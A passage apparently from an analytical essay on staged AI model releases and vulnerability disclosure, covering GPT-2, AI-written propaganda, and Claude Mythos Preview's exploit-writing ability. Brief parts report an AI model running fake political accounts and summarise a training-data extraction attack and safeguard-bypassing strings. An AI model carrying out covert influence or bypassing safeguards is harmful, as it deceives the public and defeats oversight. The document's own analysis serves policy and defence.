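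In August, the surveys made OpenAI "generally more cautious about releasing language models", but in November the small gain from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to release the largest model. That gain was relative to the model OpenAI itself had released in August. Relative to the May model, the gain was 0.84. Each step of a staged release can look safe when it is compared only with the one before, and the same problem arises when several laboratories each compare their models with the latest ones available. The November comparison was a fair way to predict the added risk of releasing the largest model, because anyone could already download the 774-million-parameter model, but it does not show that the whole series added little risk.

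### Fine-tuning on extremist writing

The Middlebury researchers looked specifically at extremists, who they reasoned might not care much about fake news but would want to flood online discussions with commentary from their own point of view. A language model could produce such commentary in large quantities if it had learned to express their ideology.

The researchers collected texts representing four ideologies (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism) and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection. They gave every copy the same neutral opening about the dangers facing the world and generated about 50 passages from each. Because ideology can't be reliably scored directly, they compared the passages' characteristic vocabulary with that of the source texts and checked whether software could sort the passages into four groups. The vocabulary matched well,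 and the groups were fairly distinct.

The models' output sometimes contradicted the ideology they were trained to imitate. One model trained on a text rebutting criticisms of Christianity produced a passage attacking Christianity, then returned to its usual position. The researchers had not yet tested whether readers found the passages persuasive or whether experts could recognise them as fake. The study shows that GPT-2 could imitate an ideology's language, but not that the imitation would recruit anyone.

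Its results on detection were more worrying for defenders. Grover identified 96% of GPT-2's ordinary news articles, according to Zellers's article in The Gradient, but it recognised only a small share of the fine-tuned extremist passages. It still nearly always classified human-written text correctly. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a defence effective against the published model could largely fail once someone alters the model's weights.

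Middlebury returned to the subject in 2020, after GPT-3 came out, with a report by McGuffie and Newhouse on how extremists might use GPT-3 or hypothetical models that nobody controlled. OpenAI could cut off a GPT-3 customer who tried to produce propaganda, but not someone who had downloaded GPT-2.

### Talk of misuse, but little action

OpenAI also looked for real attackers by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It reasoned that public discussion would give early warning of what people were developing in private. It consulted security experts and talked with policymakers in defence and intelligence.

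OpenAI found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but not carrying it out. Some talked about using the model for spam and phishing, where an attacker sends many messages and needs only a few to succeed. A few stated explicit plans, but OpenAI found no sign that any of them had written code for this, and those who discussed misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning. The discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media coverage of GPT-2's announcement had prompted the discussions, which suggests that OpenAI's warning gave a few people the idea.

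At least three explanations fit these findings. GPT-2 may have been nearly useless to attackers, because someone still had to check its output and discard the nonsense. The delay may have been long enough for people to prepare or for would-be attackers to lose interest. Or people may have misused GPT-2 without OpenAI noticing. OpenAI would have seen roughly the same thing in each case, so its findings are weak evidence for any one explanation.

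OpenAI's finding of no visible misuse is only weak evidence that GPT-2 was useless to attackers, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone initially considers the three explanations equally likely, and thinks the chance of finding no visible misuse would be 99% if GPT-2 were useless to attackers and 90% under each of the other two. After learning that OpenAI found none, they should raise the probability that GPT-2 was useless from 33% to about 35% and lower the other two to about 32% each. Better monitoring would have made the result more informative, because misuse would have been less likely to go unnoticed.

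One incident shows that the third explanation is realistic. In October 2019, before OpenAI released the largest model, a Harvard student named Max Weiss used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them through a US government website. They made up more than half of the comments on the proposal. In a survey he ran, people did no better than chance at telling them from comments by humans. Weiss withdrew his comments and published an account of the incident. Someone with worse intentions would have kept quiet, and OpenAI, which was monitoring forums, would probably have missed the comments.

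This was close to the fake campaign against net neutrality that Zelikman had worried about. It also counts against the claim that GPT-2 was useless for deception. The model was suited to short comments on a single subject because they left little room for contradictions. But one successful demonstration does not show how many people wanted to do the same.

Events after OpenAI published the weights in November 2019 are only weak evidence about whether the delay worked. If it had worked purely by keeping the model from people eager to misuse it, misuse should have risen after the release. OpenAI told the US government in 2024 that it had seen no significant misuse, which makes that explanation less likely. But the release may have come too late to matter, because better models soon replaced GPT-2, or the misuse may have gone undetected.

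It is also unclear whether defenders used the time to protect anyone. Kreps and McCain wrote in *Taking GPT-2 Head to Head with the New York Times* that OpenAI had delayed the full release so that it could monitor use and put appropriate safeguards in place. The monitoring took place, but the main results of the nine months were surveys, experimental detectors, a template for sharing models and discussions about publication norms. These were valuable, but they were closer to diagnosing a software flaw than to patching it, and a vendor is expected to have a patch by the end of an embargo.

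### Language models in later influence operations

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI warned in February 2019 that people might use language models to write misleading news and automate fake posts. Several years later, some people did so with more capable models.

One well-documented case is DCWeekly, a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Wack and colleagues (2025) found that it began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles from other publications in September 2023. This let the website publish more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people who read samples in a survey found them about as persuasive and credible as its earlier ones. The result is close to what OpenAI had predicted, though it came nearly four years after the release of the full GPT-2.

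In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel over the previous three months. They had used its models to write comments and articles in several languages, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, and fix code. OpenAI concluded that using the models had not meaningfully increased the audience of any of them. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts. Claude wrote material and decided when the accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. Many real users interacted with the accounts, but nothing they posted went viral.

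Like OpenAI's monitoring in 2019, these reports are incomplete because a company cannot see what someone does with downloaded weights on a private computer. The known cases therefore mostly involve closed models, but this does not show that propagandists prefer them. Nobody knows how many operations use open models.

Company reports may also understate how well influence operations succeed. The operations a company catches may be clumsier than those it misses, and audiences are hard to measure when accounts are fake and campaigns spread across several websites. But companies have no obvious reason to hide operations that failed, and independent researchers have also found that many operations struggle to attract real readers. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that writing is only a small part of a propagandist's work.

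The 2019 forecast was therefore more accurate about what people would do than about when they would do it or how much they would achieve. Propagandists adopted language models for the tasks OpenAI had listed, but GPT-2 was probably too unreliable for most of them. OpenAI came close to recognising this in November 2019, when it wrote that misuse would become more likely as models grew more reliable and coherent.

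If most of the danger came from models that appeared years later, withholding GPT-2 for nine months could have reduced it only by helping people prepare for those models. The surveys and detection research may have helped them do so to some extent.

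## Models that find software flaws, and flaws in AI systems themselves

The weakest point in OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure was that no vendor could patch the problem GPT-2 raised. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Vendors can patch those flaws, so the comparison should fit Mythos Preview much better.

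### Who received Mythos Preview, and why

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to organisations that build or defend important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credit for using the model. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but hoped to release similar models once safeguards could block their most dangerous output.

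Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, which is known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. The programmer Willison found the patch, dated 25 March, in OpenBSD's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

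Anthropic had already found old flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, a model its customers could use. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those into complete attacks. Their team had tried both models on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181, according to a passage Willison quotes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). People who could run such a model but could not write an exploit themselves are in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

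Outside testers broadly agreed that Claude Mythos Preview was an advance. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). But the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

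### Comparisons with GPT-2 at the time

Journalists immediately saw the resemblance to 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* noted that Jack Clark, who had defended GPT-2's staged release before Congress as OpenAI's policy director, later co-founded Anthropic. The article argued that Anthropic had real evidence this time. OpenBSD's developers could look at the code and see the mistake, whereas in 2019 nobody could say how many readers a text generator would deceive.

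Willison acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but thought the caution was justified. Other security researchers and open-source developers had been reporting for weeks that AI tools were suddenly producing good reports of real flaws. Their accounts made Anthropic's more believable, but also suggested that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than the announcement implied.

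In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier pressed that second point. He called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain in detail. His criticism is compatible with AISI's results, which concerned attacks more than the discovery of flaws. Anthropic itself says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws. If so, the case for withholding Mythos Preview rests mostly on its ability to write exploits.

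### Disclosing the flaws and withholding the model

Anthropic was withholding both the details of thousands of individual flaws and a model that could find more.

The individual flaws closely fit the practice of software disclosure, because each is in a particular program whose vendor or volunteer maintainers can patch it. Anthropic is in the same position as any other outside finder, since it did not write the faulty code. Throughout 2026, its policy was to report a flaw privately and publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one came sooner.

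During the embargo, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, which is a string of characters calculated from the details. Nobody can practically work out the flaw from its hash, but once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches. This partly answers Schneier, because the company cannot quietly change a finding later. The hash does not show whether a secret finding is serious, or even real.

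Responsible disclosure suits Mythos Preview itself less well than the flaws it finds. Once a vendor has repaired a flaw, publishing the details does little harm to anyone who has installed the patch. No similar repair would make Mythos Preview safe to publish, because even if every flaw it had found so far were fixed, someone could still use it to look for others, including in programs not yet written. Anthropic can try to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but this controls who benefits from the model's skill and doesn't remove anything an attacker could exploit.

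Withholding the model therefore resembles withholding an attack tool, as OpenAI did with GPT-2's weights. But in the meantime Anthropic's partners could repair their own software, whereas OpenAI's partners studied how convincing machine-written text was.

### More flaws than maintainers can patch

At launch, Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It published an initial update on 22 May, about halfway through that period. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

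Patching was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic said this was partly because most of the 90-day embargoes had not yet run out. But some maintainers had also asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Companies using a publicly available Claude model to scan their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thought they were faster largely because they did not have to disclose the flaws to volunteers.

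The figures had grown considerably by November, as Anthropic's dashboard of open-source findings shows. They include discoveries by several Claude models.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings that Anthropic reported after this review | 1,862 |
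| Findings that Anthropic reported without it | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. There were also too few people for the earlier steps. Outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic had not managed to report all of those they confirmed. Maintainers had patched an average of about 90 flaws a month since April, and at that rate the rest would take around four years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic may not notice every patch.

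Patrick Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, thinks the official figures are too favorable. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of hashes, while Anthropic's headline total was 629. He also doubted the 94% rate at which the outside firms confirmed findings. In October Anthropic began offering maintainers a scanner whose results no person checks first. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, published their verdicts on 34 of its reports. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones, and had yet to assess nine. The six were about a quarter of the reports they had assessed, although one project is a small sample.

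Garrity could credit 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic. He found records of attackers exploiting only two of them, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The figure is hard to interpret because attackers may have had little use for these flaws, or maintainers may have patched them in time, which was the programme's purpose.

OpenAI's work on Linux suggests that the volume will not fall soon. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that in mid-October OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the kernel, the core of the operating system. It produced 948 working exploits that could turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a computer, at about $1,279 each. During the ten-day run, other people patched more than 100 other kernel flaws of the same kind.

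### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026, Anthropic and Google's Project Zero both decided to give maintainers less time to fix flaws, even though maintainers were already overworked. Project Zero also dropped the extra 30 days it had allowed for installing a patch.

| | Anthropic | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline in late 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
| Later deadlines | 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, from 1 January 2027 | 60 days from 2 February 2027, then 30 from 3 January 2028 |
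| Effect of an early patch | Full details normally follow 30 days after the patch | None; the date of publication stays the same |
| Extra time | 14 days on request if the vendor is making progress | None, except occasionally for hardware |

The main reason for shorter disclosure periods is that other people are now more likely to find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) presents the company's shorter periods as a response to AI-enabled discovery. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the company had previously assumed that vendors wrote patches at human speed and that independent rediscovery was unlikely, but "neither assumption holds today".

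Under Rescorla's 2004 condition, whether disclosure is worthwhile depends heavily on the rate of rediscovery. At Ozment's rate, secret use of a flaw had to do about 12 times as much harm as public use to justify disclosure, but at a rate of 50% it would only have to do slightly more harm than public use. Nobody has yet measured the new rate well. Garrity reports that the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two in early September to about 1,670 in early November, and thinks other people are finding the flaws first. If so, that would support the shorter deadlines, but some duplicates may be flaws that Claude found twice.

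Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to delay publishing the details of a flaw after it is patched. Project Zero now assumes that attackers can turn a patch into an exploit almost at once, so it thinks withholding the details for another month mostly gives users a false sense of security. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) quotes the team as calling this assumption "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". Anthropic still waits 30 days so that users can install the patch before attackers have full instructions.

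A recent Linux flaw gives each of them some support. An Anthropic researcher reported a mistake in the kernel's networking code that could let a remote attacker take over some servers. The kernel's developers released a patch in mid-October, but on 31 October Red Hat and the makers of Ubuntu, who package Linux for their users, were still preparing their own versions. Anyone could study the original patch during those two weeks. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins saw what looked like attackers searching for vulnerable servers, but Hackaday had seen no large-scale attacks by 6 November. A patch reveals a flaw, but attackers may still need some time to exploit it.

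Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unrepaired flaws to attackers. They also worried that a strict deadline would make them repair flaws found by Project Zero before more serious ones found by others. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Hutchins warned that software maintainers were eventually "just going to burn out and give up".

Arora and colleagues found in the 2000s that deadlines work by pressuring vendors that could move faster. They are much less effective with a volunteer who already spends every evening on security reports. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic tries to allow for this by including a suggested patch where possible and agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. In November, the company also made an exception to its 90-day deadline, giving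 maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that had already passed it.

### Defenders outside the programme

An embargo normally keeps all users equally uninformed about a flaw, but Glasswing gave some defenders a much better tool than others had. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, participants originally had to keep their discoveries confidential, which critics thought could leave smaller organisations exposed.

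Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US Congress, argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about an urgent risk, as Quartz (2026) reported in May. Anthropic then let participants share what they learned if they followed responsible disclosure practices. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners had originally asked for confidentiality, according to Tech Brew. A company with an unrepaired flaw in its own product has good reason to want confidentiality, but it is harder to defend when the flaw is in a component that thousands of other companies also use.

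Other closed programmes have the same difficulty. IBM and Red Hat found and fixed more than 400 flaws in popular Java libraries, which are collections of reusable code. They gave customers the patches but did not name the libraries. According to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), everyone else must wait for the public version of each patch. In the meantime, a customer who leaked a patch would reveal a flaw to attackers before most users could fix it.

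The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, pointed out how much power Anthropic had as a single company holding exploits for almost every well-known software project. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* adds that this makes the company's model weights more attractive to thieves. EFF made a similar complaint about OpenAI in 2019, but GPT-2 was not a tool for breaking into other people's computers.

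Anthropic has widened access in stages. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need such tools eventually. Its partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in surveys covering April to July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That total counts discoveries, so it does not show how many people the programme has protected.

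### Later releases

A week after Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refuses fewer requests about security. It gave the model to a vetted group of vendors and researchers and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its wider access programme. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* also compared this release to GPT-2, and noted that openly downloadable models tend to match closed ones within months.

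Both companies then moved from withholding models to restricting how they could be used. In June Anthropic made a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, widely available but blocked its use for cyber work that could serve either attack or defence. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published in August, described an arrangement in which customers could run the less restricted Mythos 5 inside a security product and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but could not ask the model to write an exploit.

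This lets more defenders benefit without using the model directly. The approach depends on checking that customers scan only their own code, because a good description of a flaw in popular open-source software is also useful to attackers. For people who need more freedom, Anthropic introduced three levels of vetted access in October. The least restricted level is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic and the US government vet its members together.

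OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's safety framework. The version released in September refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers the full capabilities.

These are examples of structured access, like the API through which OpenAI sold GPT-3, so the companies can still reverse them. The companies have not committed to publishing the weights of any of these models, so the arrangement lacks the final step of software disclosure, which is publication.

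### How long the head start lasts

Restricted access provides what Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. She thinks that trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading will usually fail in the long run, because they become cheaper to reproduce, and that society should therefore use the buffer to prepare. On this view, a delay can succeed even if everyone eventually gets the model, provided defenders have done enough by then.

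The buffer for Mythos Preview ends when attackers can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Counted from the announcement on 7 April, that lag would end the buffer between early August and early November. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that he expected the buffer to last about six months. In June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

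AISI's figure is only a rough guide because it averages the lag over many tasks, and may understate the lag for the skill that set Mythos Preview apart. The buffer would also be shorter if someone stole the weights, and longer for attackers who cannot afford the computers to run a large open model.

Even seven months is short compared with the time that repairs take. One 90-day embargo takes up three-quarters of a four-month buffer and nearly half of a seven-month one, and users must then install the patch. These short buffers are a better argument for 30-day deadlines than a general wish to hurry vendors. They also mean that finding flaws sooner has limited value once maintainers have more reports than they can handle. Anthropic has started to fund this part of the work, with $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software.

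Whether a single buffer is enough depends on whether people are using up a limited supply of flaws, the question that divided Rescorla and Ozment. Stamos described two possibilities. If models are only slightly better than the best human experts, the number of flaws to find and fix may be huge but finite, and defenders could gain a permanent advantage. If each new model reveals kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined, defenders will need a new buffer every time. OpenAI's 948 exploits came six months after Glasswing began, so the supply in Linux was not close to running out, though it could still be finite.

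### Reporting flaws in AI systems

The practices for disclosing software flaws also apply to flaws in AI products themselves, the first of the two problems in the 2018 report on malicious use. These products have vendors, and some researchers already report flaws to them as they would to a software company. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later.

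The researchers distinguished between blocking the trick they had used, which OpenAI could do, and fixing the underlying vulnerability, which was that language models memorise some of their training text. Another trick might expose that text again. A patch for a typical software flaw corrects the faulty code, but a language model's vendor often does not know which part to correct. The end of an embargo is therefore a less reliable sign that it is safe to publish a flaw in a language model.

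AI companies also keep more control over when flaws in their own systems are made public than they allow other vendors. Under the terms of its bug bounty, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, Anthropic supports their right to publish but asks them not to mention a flaw to anyone until it confirms in writing that they may. When Anthropic reports flaws to other vendors, it sets a deadline after which it can publish without their agreement. Its general policy for reports about its own systems still has the old name, *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. Under that policy, reports about the safety of its models go to a separate channel.

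*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a more uniform system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard form so that companies could quickly understand and reproduce the problem. Companies would accept reports of many kinds of flaws, including harmful behaviour that traditional security programmes often exclude, and would promise not to take legal action against people who investigated in good faith.

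They also wanted a shared body to pass reports to everyone affected, much as CERT/CC does for software. Such a body is at least as necessary for AI, because a method that defeats one company's safeguards often works on competitors' models too, as the character strings described by Seger and colleagues did. A researcher who warned only one company would leave other companies' users exposed, and would have no way to reach everyone running a downloaded model.
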